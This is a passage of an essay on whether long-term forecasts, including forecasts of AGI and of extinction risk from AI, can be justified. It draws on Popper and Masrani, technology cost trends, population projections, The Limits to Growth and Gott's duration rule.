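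The problem also affects everyday choices. Masrani quotes the philosopher Mark Colyvan on choosing between pizza and Chinese food. If there is any chance, however tiny, that you will play the Pasadena game after the pizza, then ordering pizza has no expected value either, and you can't compare it with any other option. Most people would say that a theory proves too much if it can't be used to choose dinner. Masrani agrees, but blames the theory that we must always assign probabilities and maximise expected value.

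Masrani thinks we can still use probability for parties and dice, because it is only a tool and nobody has to use it where it doesn't help. A longtermist could reply that it is useful to ignore the Pasadena game and to assign probabilities to the future of humanity. Masrani calls this "a perfectly legitimate response", but says the longtermist must then defend those assumptions with data or a physical theory. Masrani thinks longtermists can't use theory, because of Popper's proof, and don't use data.

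This requirement is principled, since it applies equally to dice, party guests and humanity. It also makes the argument from infinity unnecessary. A host can forecast attendance at his party because he has data, such as how many people he invited and how often his friends fail to turn up. Whether anyone can forecast AGI then depends on what data there are and how far we can extrapolate from them, and counting possible futures can't settle that. Masrani's test of usefulness is also slow for long-term predictions. Until the predicted date arrives, we can only check whether similar methods have worked before, as climate scientists do with their old projections.

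### Climate policy and the growth of knowledge

Daniel tested Popper's argument on climate change. Between now and 2100, people will learn a great deal about solar cells, batteries, carbon capture and ways of deliberately cooling the planet. Nobody can predict what those discoveries will be, but they will strongly affect how much damage climate change does. Daniel assumed nobody in the discussion would accept that we can't plan for climate change, which follows if we can't plan for anything that depends on unpredictable knowledge.

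A sceptic can reply that the argument covers only the future of human society, and that the climate is a physical system. This reply works for the physics of climate, because how much heat carbon dioxide traps doesn't depend on what anyone discovers. We have no comparable law for predicting when researchers will build AGI, and Masrani is right that this is a difference in kind.

But a government needs more than physics to make a climate policy. Suppose it is deciding whether to build a sea wall that should last until 2100. It needs to know how high the sea will rise, which depends partly on how much people emit. It also needs to know how many people will live behind the wall and whether engineers will find a cheaper way to protect them. Emissions, population and engineering are all part of the future of human society, so the argument still applies to climate policy even when it is restricted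 to human society.

Another commenter argued that the two cases differ because climate change was already happening, so we had measurements of it and knew where to look for more, whereas nobody had yet built human-level AI. Daniel replied that nobody had observed six degrees of warming either. He granted that discussions of climate change were much better grounded than discussions of AI safety, but thought this was a difference of degree.

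Daniel's argument is the stronger one for policy. Planners combine what they know well with what they can only guess, and the sea wall depends on both. He also warned against leaving the guesses out, and blamed that habit for books such as *The Population Bomb*, which forecast mass famine in the 1970s. If people can sensibly plan a sea wall without knowing what engineers will invent, then a forecast that depends on future knowledge can still be useful. A sceptic has to show that forecasts of AGI depend on future knowledge much more heavily, which is plausible but needs evidence about AI.

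### Masrani against Brett Hall

In 2023 Masrani took the other side of this argument. Argentina had just elected Javier Milei, a follower of the Austrian school of economics, as president, and Masrani proposed judging the school's theories by whether Argentina's economy improved over the next four years. Brett Hall, who hosts a podcast about David Deutsch's ideas, did not think anyone could have expectations to compare the results with. He had said on Twitter that all predictions involving people are prophecies.

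In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, Masrani answers that we predict what people will do all the time, for example that a landlord will get upset if you stop paying rent. Masrani also claims that Hall's view contradicts itself, because if every prediction about people had to be wrong, you could predict the opposite and be right. The logic is sound, but it proves very little. Either "AGI by 2071" or "no AGI by 2071" must be right, but knowing this doesn't help anyone find out which. Masrani accepts that we learn which predictions succeed only by making them and checking.

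A better argument in the essay is that Hall's view proves too much. If nobody could say what to expect from a policy, nobody could discover that it had failed. Popper thought good political institutions make it easy to detect bad policies and remove them without violence, so on Hall's reading Popper would have refuted himself. Masrani had spent February 2021 defending his view against this kind of objection. It works against Hall because Hall's claim is unrestricted.

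To show where the limit lies, Masrani compares two of Milei's own forecasts. In one, Milei says that technological progress will bring an economic "singularity", an age of radical abundance, but gives no date. Masrani rejects this as a prediction about the course of human history. In the other, Milei says that if Argentina lifted its currency controls without a strong rise in public confidence, inflation would reach about 150% in a good case and 450% in a bad one. Masrani calls forecasts like this "completely fine", because they concern specific events under specific conditions at specific times, so that we can check them afterwards. (The passage quoted from Milei doesn't actually say how soon inflation would rise, but it would be easy to add.)

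"We will have AGI in the next 50 years" does fairly well by this rule. It has a time limit, unlike the singularity. It states no conditions, but a forecaster can supply them, for example that no war or ban stops the research. The event is the weak point, because people define AGI differently. If they agree on a test for it beforehand, the forecast meets all three requirements.

Masrani could reply that the rule is meant to be used with the account of prediction the essay takes from Popper, in which we deduce a forecast from a theory and the present conditions, and that nobody has a theory from which to deduce the date of AGI. But some of the essay's examples don't meet that standard. Masrani predicts that Hall will either rebut the essay or publicly change his mind, because that is what followers of Popper do. This is a rough generalisation about a group of people, and Masrani notes that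 Hall will probably create a little new knowledge before he answers.

The essay also lists social predictions that Popper considered legitimate, such as "You cannot have full employment without inflation" and "You cannot make a revolution without causing a reaction". Each rules something out, so a single counterexample would refute it. Some claims about AI have the same form, for instance that nobody can reach AGI just by making today's models larger. A sceptic who makes that claim is doing what Popper recommended, and is also predicting what people will be able to achieve.

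Masrani's rule is a good test of whether a forecast is clear enough to check, but not of whether there are any grounds for it. "A million people will live on Mars by 2071" passes as easily as the AGI forecast does. So if "nonsensical" means too vague to be wrong, a good definition of AGI can fix the problem. If it means groundless, the rule doesn't support either side.

### Forecasts without a reference class

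The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different sceptical argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay on their site, AI as Normal Technology. They say a forecaster could persuade a sceptic to accept a probability in three ways: by pointing to similar past cases, by deriving the number from a theory, or by appealing to a good record on other questions. They argue that none of these works for the risk that AI will wipe out humanity.

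Car insurers can estimate risk well from past cases because they have records of many similar drivers. Such a group of comparable cases is called a *reference class*. Narayanan and Kapoor say that human extinction caused by AI has no good reference class, because it would be unlike anything that has happened. Astronomers can use theory to estimate how often a catastrophic asteroid impact occurs, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress.

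That leaves the forecaster's record, which is hard to use for rare events. Imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1% and so hugely overstates one-in-a-million risks. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that we would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the difference in the forecasters' Brier scores. Their calculation assumes that the forecasters predict different events. If they predict the same ones, most of the luck cancels out and about 80,000 forecasts would be enough, but few people make that many in a lifetime.

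The estimates vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on other questions, gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

This argument may prove too much. Governments spend heavily on preventing nuclear war between great powers, which has never happened, and few people think they should stop until they have a reference class for it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves discuss Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015. No country had ever left the euro, but forecasters could compare an exit with other failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties.

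Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this objection. They say that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind", with coin tosses at one end of the scale, the forecast about Greece well along it and extinction by AI at the far end. The parallel cases don't refute them, because they never claim that every forecast without a clean reference class is worthless. But the cases show that they need to say at what point on the scale a forecast becomes too weak to use, which depends on what we want to use it for.

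They answer that forecasts of extinction are too weak to justify costly government policies. They don't object to such forecasting as research, or to companies using the results. But a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and a guess doesn't meet that standard. This is a principled reason to limit the objection to government policy, but the principle is a political one about what governments may impose on people, not about what anyone should believe.

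*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff 2023) combines several reference classes in different ways and gets starting probabilities of extinction from AGI by 2070 that range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. So reference classes do exist, but a range this wide supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint more than it answers it. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman 2024), by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities for unique events on other grounds, including that they let people say what they expect with more nuance. That is a good reason to state a probability, but it doesn't show that a government should trust it.

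The AGI forecast is easier to defend than the forecast of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasting AI milestones is worthwhile, because the events are less rare and forecasters can build up a relevant record. But they worry about how AGI is defined. When they wrote, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. But they thought that passing exams was little evidence of whether AI could do people's jobs. A definition that makes AGI easy to check can therefore leave out much of what made the forecast interesting.

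### What follows if nobody knows

A sceptic who has no grounds for forecasting AGI has none for forecasting its absence either, so they can't consistently treat its absence as the safe assumption. Popper's argument leads to the same result, because knowing that there will be no AGI before 2071 would require knowing that nobody will have the necessary ideas by then, or that something will stop people from using them.

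People often slip from "nobody knows" to "nothing will happen". In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander calls this mistake the *safe uncertainty fallacy*, which is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He says that people had long reasoned this way about when advanced AI would arrive, and that events whose timing is unknown sometimes turn out to happen soon.

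Alexander was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen (2023) argues in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press when it was introduced, and that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including human extinction, is unlikely. He concludes that we should go ahead with AI.

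Alexander asks how the conclusion could follow. If a hundred-mile-long alien starship were approaching the Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but that would hardly be a reason to relax. If Cowen means that inventions have never wiped out humanity before, Alexander can answer with other past cases, in which more intelligent human species replaced less intelligent ones. If Cowen means that extinction is only one possibility among a hundred, the trouble is that we can make any outcome look unlikely by thinking up more alternatives to it. In the starship case, for example, the aliens might want to convert us or to buy uranium.

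Alexander's own rule has a similar weakness. He says that if you are totally uncertain whether a statement is true, you should give it a probability of 50%. Someone totally uncertain about AGI would then give 50% to its arrival within ten years and 50% to its arrival within fifty. Together these imply that it has no chance of arriving between the eleventh year and the fiftieth, a conclusion that total uncertainty can't justify.

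Cowen has another argument, which Alexander doesn't answer. Cowen imagines a critic asking whether you would board a plane if you had no idea whether it could land. He replies that we can't stay on the ground, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. In his view, we face radical uncertainty with or without AI, and with AI we at least get something in return. This is a serious reply to anyone who assumes that stopping AI development is safe.

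But it depends on Cowen's forecasts that the old stability will end soon, that AI will bring immense benefits, and that a pause would let China take the lead. These may be reasonable, but someone who is agnostic about the long-run effects of AI can't be sure of them. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar problem when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their essay on the site then called AI Snake Oil, asked how they could know this if forecasts of that risk are so unreliable. They have a reply, which is that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom, so those people must justify their estimates first. That may be a good rule for legislators, but it isn't evidence that restrictions would increase the risk.

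Unpredictability alone is therefore not a reason to go ahead or to stop. Anyone who recommends either is relying on a forecast, or on a moral or political rule about what to do without one.

### Acting on weak forecasts

Planners often have to act without a forecast they trust. One way is *robust decision making*, which the research organisation RAND helped to develop. Lempert, Steven Popper and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*. Planners usually predict the future and then choose the best plan for it. In robust decision making, they start with a plan, test it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and look for what the futures where it fails have in common. They then change the plan so that it fails in fewer of them.

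In 2005 a water agency in Southern California made a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures, with different assumptions about the climate, the cost of imported water and the agency's success in recycling. In 120 of them, costs were at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. Nearly all the high costs came from three things happening together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the share of rain reaching the underground reservoirs fell by at least 3%, and climate change cut imports more than expected.

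The agency didn't have to decide how likely this combination was. RAND tested a version of the plan that kept the same first steps but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. This cut the number of expensive futures from 120 to about 30. Adding more recycling and storing more water from wet years cut it to 25, and the agency chose that version. According to Lempert and colleagues, even customers who doubted climate change supported it.

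Planners have since used such methods on a much larger scale. The US government and seven states tested their options for the Colorado River in 23,508 possible futures reaching to 2060. Smith, Zagona and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning*, argue that the river needs this approach because its long drought was unexpectedly severe and projections of its future flow vary widely. Bonham (2023), in *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, develops tools for the negotiations over how to share the river after 2026.

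The method still requires judgement about the future, because somebody has to choose which futures to test, and a plan can fail in one that nobody included. The 120 failures out of 200 don't imply a 60% probability of failure, because nobody claimed that the futures were equally likely. But the method requires planners to assume much less than a forecast does. To test a pension scheme or a school curriculum against AGI arriving in ten years, in forty years or never, they only have to accept that each of these could happen.

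Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend AI policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander added that such policies should also do good if the risk is high. Some policies may meet both conditions, but a long halt to AI research probably doesn't, because it would be very expensive if the risk is negligible, though it might be essential if the risk is high. In such cases planners have to ask how likely the danger is.

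Even then, a rough answer may be enough. Suppose a college can spend £2 million now to make its courses easier to change, which would save it £20 million if AGI arrives within fifty years and nothing otherwise. Ignoring interest, the spending is worthwhile if the chance of AGI in that time is above 10%. A principal who thinks the chance is between 20% and 70% can go ahead without narrowing it down, but one who can only say that it is between 2% and 40% needs better evidence.

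## When a trend can be extrapolated

We can't calculate from a physical law whether the chance of AGI is nearer 2% or 40%. Most forecasts about technology and society start from a trend instead. Masrani, like Popper, distrusts such forecasts, but people have been extrapolating trends for long enough that we can check how often it has worked.

### What Popper had against trends

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper held that laws and trends differ in logical form. A law covers every case there will ever be, but "The population of England rose throughout the nineteenth century" describes one period and implies nothing about the twentieth century. Popper argued that a trend itself needs an explanation, so it can't be the basis of an unconditional prediction, though he didn't deny that trends exist or that it is useful to notice them.

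Popper thought that confusing trends with laws was the central mistake of historicism. In a passage that Masrani quotes, he accuses historicists of lacking the imagination to picture the conditions under which their favourite trend would disappear. In 1980 the philosopher Richard Hudelson disputed that Marx had made this mistake, and argued that Popper had failed to show that there can't be laws of social development.

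Masrani argues that trends stop. He gives the example of parents whose child grows one foot in the first year and is two feet tall by the second, and who therefore expect the child to be fifty feet tall at age fifty. He calls this mistake "false linearity", a term he takes from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg.

Doctors routinely extrapolate children's heights. If a healthy five-year-old has been growing six centimetres a year, a doctor will expect about twelve more by age seven. The doctor knows what makes children grow and roughly when growth stops, and so wouldn't apply the same rate to a thirty-year-old.

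In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper accepted that some trends can be explained, and that an explained trend lasts as long as the conditions that produce it. Once we state those conditions, we have the kind of conditional prediction he approved of. The Sun's slow brightening is an explained trend, which is why astronomers can forecast it so far ahead.

A bare trend differs in kind from a law, but a trend with a known cause falls between them. How far ahead we can extrapolate it depends on how well we understand the cause and how long the cause will last, and both are matters of degree. Masrani is right that every trend in human affairs will stop eventually, but to forecast the next fifty years we need to know when a trend will stop.

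### Measuring how reliable a trend is

Even if nobody fully understands what drives a trend, we can find out how well similar trends have held up. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) did this for technology costs. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. The records covered between 8 and 79 years.

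They described every technology with the same simple model, a *random walk with drift*. If y is the natural logarithm of the cost in a given year, then

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + a random shock

where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change and K is the typical size of a shock. Using logarithms means that a steady percentage fall counts as a steady drift. Shocks accumulate in this model, because each year starts from wherever the last one ended. If we fitted a straight line instead, we would be assuming that costs return to the line after a bad year.

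To test the model, Farmer and Lafond pretended to be at some date in the past. They estimated the drift from the five most recent yearly changes, forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with what happened. They did this for every possible starting date, which gave them 6,391 forecasts. In the simplest version of the model, the average squared error should be

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

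where τ is the horizon in years and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The first term comes from future shocks, which add up over time. The second comes from misjudging the drift, since a small mistake about the yearly change grows with every year it is carried forward. When the horizon is longer than the record, the second term is the larger one. A forecaster who looks further ahead than back should worry more about having got the trend wrong than about later surprises.

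The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond could explain this by assuming that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Longer records gave smaller errors, at least up to the 16 yearly changes they tested in detail. At the longest horizons, where they had less data, progress was usually a little slower than forecast.

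Their figures for solar panels, from 2013, can serve as an example. The record had 33 yearly changes, the drift was −0.10 (a fall of about 10% a year) and K was 0.15. Here is what their corrected formula gives for five and fifty years:

| | 5 years ahead | 50 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Future shocks (τ) | 5 | 50 |
| Misjudged drift (τ²/m) | 0.8 | 76 |
| Typical error in the logarithm of cost | 0.47 | 2.3 |
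| Central forecast (starting cost = 100) | 61 | 0.7 |
| 95% range | 24 to 153 | 0.007 to 61 |
| Chance that panels cost more than at the start | 14% | 1.5% |

At five years, the top of the forecast range is about six times the bottom. At fifty, it is about 8,000 times the bottom, so the forecast is nearly useless for estimating a price. Yet we can be more confident at fifty years than at five that panels will have become cheaper, because the expected fall in price grows faster than the error. With a record of only five yearly changes, the typical error at fifty years would double to 4.6, and the chance that panels cost more would rise back to 14%.

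We can already check the first ten years. The central forecast for 2023 was about 34 cents per watt in 2020 dollars. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives the actual figure as 26 cents, a difference well within the expected error.

The fifty-year column is less reliable. Farmer and Lafond mostly tested forecasts of up to 20 years, and their formula assumes that the drift never changes. It also doesn't account for the cost of materials. A square metre of panel produces roughly 200 watts in full sun, so by the central forecast it would cost about a dollar in 2063, which is less than its glass costs now. Either the trend will slow before then or people will make panels very differently.

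The choice of technologies also makes the test results look better than they should. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement over the whole record, but a forecaster at the time couldn't have known which those would be. Nuclear power and solar panels both came into use in the late 1950s. American nuclear electricity has since become two or three times as expensive, while the price of solar panels had fallen by a factor of about 2,330 by 2013. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) say that the great majority of technologies have not become cheaper after allowing for inflation. So the test supports extrapolating an improvement that is already well established, but it doesn't help us pick out the next technology that will improve.

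Even so, the results count against using Popper's argument to reject all forecasts that depend on new knowledge. Solar panels became cheaper because engineers kept discovering better ways to make them, and nobody could have listed those discoveries in advance. Way and colleagues point out that the costs were predictable even though the innovations behind them weren't.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

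Farmer and Lafond's model is a general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a steady percentage each year. The main alternative is *Wright's law*, in which the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. It is named after Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aeroplanes in 1936. Both laws are really trends, and they have appeared in many industries.

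*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey et al., 2017) found that the cost of solar panels fell by about 23% with each doubling of total production. Total production doubled roughly every 2.2 years, so costs fell by about 11% a year, which matches the yearly fall measured directly. When production grows at a steady rate, the law based on production and the law based on time give the same forecast. Annual production of most products grows fairly steadily, and total production grows more steadily still, because one bad year changes the total little.

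Lafond and colleagues tested both laws on 51 technologies, and Wright's did only slightly better. The test also favored Wright's law, because its forecasts used the true figures for later production, which no real forecaster would have.

The choice matters more if we want to change the future as well as predict it. A government can speed up progress by buying panels if making more of them causes the price to fall, but not if costs fall with time whatever anyone does. It's hard to tell from the data which is true, because falling prices also lead people to buy more. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of the Second World War, when governments suddenly ordered huge quantities of equipment for reasons unrelated to its price. The study found that higher demand did bring costs down, but that a simple time trend predicted them about as well.

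The two laws will also give different forecasts when production stops growing so fast. At present growth rates, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Extrapolating the cost trend over time, they forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Using Wright's law and assuming slower growth, they get $12 to $15. They can therefore estimate the effect of the coming slowdown, and it is smaller than the general uncertainty in the forecast.

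Splitting the cost of wind power into parts reveals a more serious limit. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, haven't fallen, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to put up. If both trends continue, turbines will make up a shrinking share of the total, and the cost of wind power will level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. Someone who extrapolated only the total would miss this. For solar farms, the panels and the other costs have both fallen by about 12% a year, so these trends don't imply a similar floor.

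Forecasters therefore have to decide which trend to extrapolate, and the data may not be enough to settle the choice. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 study of equipment for making hydrogen from water, found that forecasts with the same rate of learning could still differ substantially, depending on whether experience with one design or in one country also lowered costs for other designs or in other countries.

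### Trends against experts

For solar power, experts did much worse than a formula that contains no information about how a solar panel works. Way and colleagues looked at 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine research teams had made them using models of the whole energy system that inform international climate policy. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year and was always below 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year, which cuts the cost by about 80% over ten years, compared with about 23% at the average projected rate.

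The teams intended their results as projections, not forecasts, but governments still used them to judge what cutting emissions would cost. Many of the models already included Wright's law, but their builders had added limits on how quickly solar power could spread and floors below which its cost could not fall. Without these, the models tended to show an implausibly fast switch to solar. Actual costs repeatedly fell below the floors. The modellers had assumed, as Masrani would advise, that the trend would stop, but they were wrong about when. Way and colleagues knew of no evidence for such floors. Baumgärtner and Farmer later proposed a better-founded floor for wind, based on a cost that has stayed level for almost three decades.

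Baumgärtner and Farmer found that solar costs in 85% of about 570 more recent scenarios were still higher than in their own central forecast. In several, the world has less solar capacity in 2040 than it already has today. The main cause seems to be out-of-date starting figures, since correcting them closes most of the gap.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, made a more direct comparison. They took forecasts that experts had given in interviews and surveys, extrapolated past data in four ways to forecast the same technologies' costs, and checked both sets against actual costs in 2019. The extrapolations were closer, and their ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges, which were too narrow.

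For five of the six technologies, however, costs fell faster than either method had predicted. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from one of the institutes involved, cautions that the horizons were ten years at most and that all six technologies were in energy, so the errors may share a cause. Experts are also often the only source for a technology too new for anyone to have data on it. A forecaster can extrapolate the price of solar panels because people have been buying them since the 1950s. Trends in AI capability likewise describe systems that already exist, but AGI did not exist when Masrani wrote.

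### Counting people who are already born

Population forecasts are probably the best long-term forecasts about human society. In 1958 United Nations demographers projected a world population of 6.28 billion in 2000. The actual number was about 6.15 billion, so the projection was only about 2% too high.

Demographers project population by age group instead of simply extending the curve of the total. They start with the number of people of each age, work out how many will survive each year, and add births and migrants. Most of the information is available at the start, because everyone who will be over 30 in thirty years is already alive, and so are nearly all the women who will give birth in the next fifteen.

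A hypothetical country has 30 million people under 30, 20 million aged 30 to 59 and 10 million aged 60 to 89. Nobody migrates, and everyone dies at 90. A demographer doesn't know whether each generation will have just enough children to replace itself or a third fewer.

| Years from now | Each generation replaces itself | A third fewer children | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 million | 60 million | none |
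| 30 | 80 million | 70 million | 13% |
| 60 | 90 million | 63 million | 30% |
| 90 | 90 million | 42 million | 53% |

The population grows for the first thirty years in either case, even if people have too few children to replace themselves, because large young generations are taking the place of small old ones. Demographers call this *population momentum*. After sixty years, most people in the country were born after the forecast, and many of their parents were too, so a mistake about family size has had time to compound.

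The UN's central projection for world population in 2100 was about 9.1 billion in 2004, 11.2 billion in 2015 and 10.2 billion in 2024. In 2020, a group at the University of Washington forecast 8.8 billion. The projections differ mainly because of different assumptions about how many children people will have, which is hard to predict. UN demographers expected South Korea's fertility rate to recover slowly from about 1.3 children per woman, but by 2023 it had fallen to 0.72.

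The success of 1958 also involved some luck. In a review published in 2000, the US National Research Council found that UN projections for single countries were wrong by about 5% on average after five years and 17% after thirty. Errors in different countries partly cancel out in the world total. In 1951, only seven years before their good forecast, UN demographers expected at most about 3.6 billion people by 1980. The actual figure was 4.4 billion. The demographers had the age structure to work from, although the data for many countries were poor. But they did not expect antibiotics, insecticides and vaccines to cut death rates in poor countries so quickly. As Popper would have expected, new knowledge, or at least its rapid spread, made a thirty-year forecast wrong.

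### The Population Bomb

Masrani's main examples of failed extrapolation are two famous books about population and resources. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that, whatever anyone did, hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s and the world's death rate would rise substantially. He also doubted that India could ever feed itself.

Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed a few million people during the 1970s. But the world's death rate fell, and by the end of the decade India was growing roughly enough grain for its population of nearly 700 million. Ehrlich later argued that hunger and the diseases it worsens had killed hundreds of millions over the following decades. That may be true, but such deaths had been common long before 1968, and he had predicted a sharp increase.

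Masrani cites the economist Julian Simon and the statistician Hans Rosling, who blamed the failure on the assumptions that population would keep growing exponentially and that nothing else would improve. Only the second explains what went wrong in the 1970s, because population did keep growing that decade, at nearly 2% a year. Extrapolating that growth was even fairly accurate over several decades. Ehrlich wrote that population was doubling about every 35 years, which would have taken it from 3.5 billion in 1968 to 7 billion in 2003. It reached 7 billion in about 2011.

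Ehrlich was wrong about food. Farmers in India and Pakistan had begun to plant new, high-yielding varieties of wheat, developed in Mexico by Norman Borlaug and his colleagues, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. This change could already be seen in 1968. Farmers were planting the new seeds, and an American official coined the phrase "green revolution" that March. Population growth was a trend with a well-understood cause, but Ehrlich was guessing how farmers would respond to it, and he stated the guess as confidently as the trend.

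### The Limits to Growth

The second book, *The Limits to Growth* (1972), described a computer model of the world called World3. It was the work of a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Donella and Dennis Meadows. The model tracked population, industry, food, pollution and nonrenewable resources, and the links between them. For example, as industry grows, it uses up more resources, and as the best deposits run out, mining the rest takes more and more capital.

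The team ran the model many times with different assumptions. In the "standard run", which assumed that the relationships of the previous seventy years would continue, industrial output peaks early in the twenty-first century and then collapses, and population falls some decades later. If the stock of resources is doubled, pollution causes the collapse instead of scarcity. In other runs, people limit births and investment early enough, and the world settles at a comfortable level.

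Masrani treats the book as an example of mistaking trends for laws and extrapolating them. That describes one part of it fairly well. A table in the book gives the number of years that known reserves of various minerals would last if consumption kept growing exponentially. Critics have often quoted its figure for oil, 20 years, as a prediction that oil would run out in 1992. But the next column gives 50 years, based on five times the reserves, so neither figure was a forecast.

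The description doesn't fit the model. Growth stops and reverses in the standard run, so nobody can have produced that run by assuming that growth would continue. Even the summary Masrani quotes is a conditional prediction: decline will set in by 2072 unless people change the growth trends.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) predicted with confidence that growth would end within a century unless there was a major change in the system, but it didn't specify what would count as one. If growth continues past 2072, a defender of the prediction can always find some change to explain it. The prediction also depends heavily on what the model leaves out. Researchers at the University of Sussex showed in 1973 that the collapse the model predicted could be put off indefinitely if technology kept improving the supply of resources and the control of pollution by a per cent or two each year.

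In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared World3 with what had happened and found that the data fitted two of its scenarios best. One has more resources than the standard run and ends in collapse, while the other has rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline. The scenarios had hardly separated by the date of her data, so the fit couldn't show which future to expect. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's settings to match data up to about 2022. The recalibrated model still produces a collapse, with most peaks somewhat higher and a few years later than before.

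This support is weaker than it sounds, because Nebel and colleagues changed the numbers in the model but kept the structure that produces the collapse, especially the rising cost of extracting what is left of a fixed stock. The evidence so far goes against this assumption. Farmer and Lafond mention work on more than a hundred minerals, none of which changed in price by as much as a factor of ten over a century. Miners have had to use poorer deposits, but better methods have roughly made up for it. That balance is also a trend, and it could fail. The recalibrated model puts the turning point in industrial output within about a decade, so it should be clear by the late 2030s whether the balance has failed.

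## Estimates from base rates alone

Forecasters can extrapolate the price of solar panels or the size of a population from past measurements. Sometimes they have neither such measurements nor a tested theory. They may know only how long something has lasted, or how many years people have tried and failed to do something. Rules exist for turning even that into a probability, and at least one researcher has based a forecast of AGI on them.

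### Gott and the Berlin Wall

In *A grim reckoning* (1997), the Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott describes visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He knew little about East–West relations, but he reasoned that the timing of his visit was not special, so it had an even chance of falling in the middle half of the Wall's life. During that half, between a quarter and three quarters of the Wall's life has passed, so its remaining life is between a third of its current age and three times that age. Gott told a friend that there was a 50% chance the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

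He afterwards switched to the middle 95%, which runs from 1/40 of the way through to 39/40. If something has lasted a time t, the rule then gives a 95% chance that

t/39 < remaining time < 39 × t

If something has lasted for a time t, and we are observing it at a random point in its lifetime, the chance that it lasts at least another Y × t is 1/(1 + Y). Our species is about 200,000 years old, so Gott concluded that it will probably last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

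The rule has a good record. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), Gott reports on the 313 heads of state and government in office on 27 May 1993, the day he published the rule. Of the 312 cases settled by 2003, 295 (94.6%) fell within the rule's 95% range.

The top of the range is 1,521 times the bottom, and the physicist Carlton Caves remarks in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that anyone could succeed with ranges that wide. He looks instead at what the rule implies about particular cases. It gives a woman on her fiftieth birthday an even chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150.

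Caves illustrates the mistake with an example. Kidnappers drug you and set a timer that will release poison gas after 30 minutes. If you wake and hear the timer but can't see it, you can reasonably give yourself an even chance of being in the first 15 minutes. If you then see that it has run for 20 minutes, you know you have ten left, but Gott's rule gives you a two in three chance of having longer. The argument about random timing holds only while you don't know the thing's age, but you need the age to make a forecast. Once you learn the age, you should keep what you already believed about how long such things last and rule out only the lifetimes shorter than that age.

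In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Six were over ten years old, and on each of these he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined. Caves (2008) reports that all six had died and that he would have won every bet.

Gott replied that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition, and that his ranges would be right for at least 22 of the 24. Both men are correct, but forecasters usually face Caves's question, which is about one particular thing of known age. Gott also accepts that more information improves a forecast. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, he had 2,795 days left in office, and the rule's range was 3 to 4,953. Using the terms of earlier presidents narrowed the range to between 72 and 4,295 days, and adding the two-term limit and the chances of death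 or defeat narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796.

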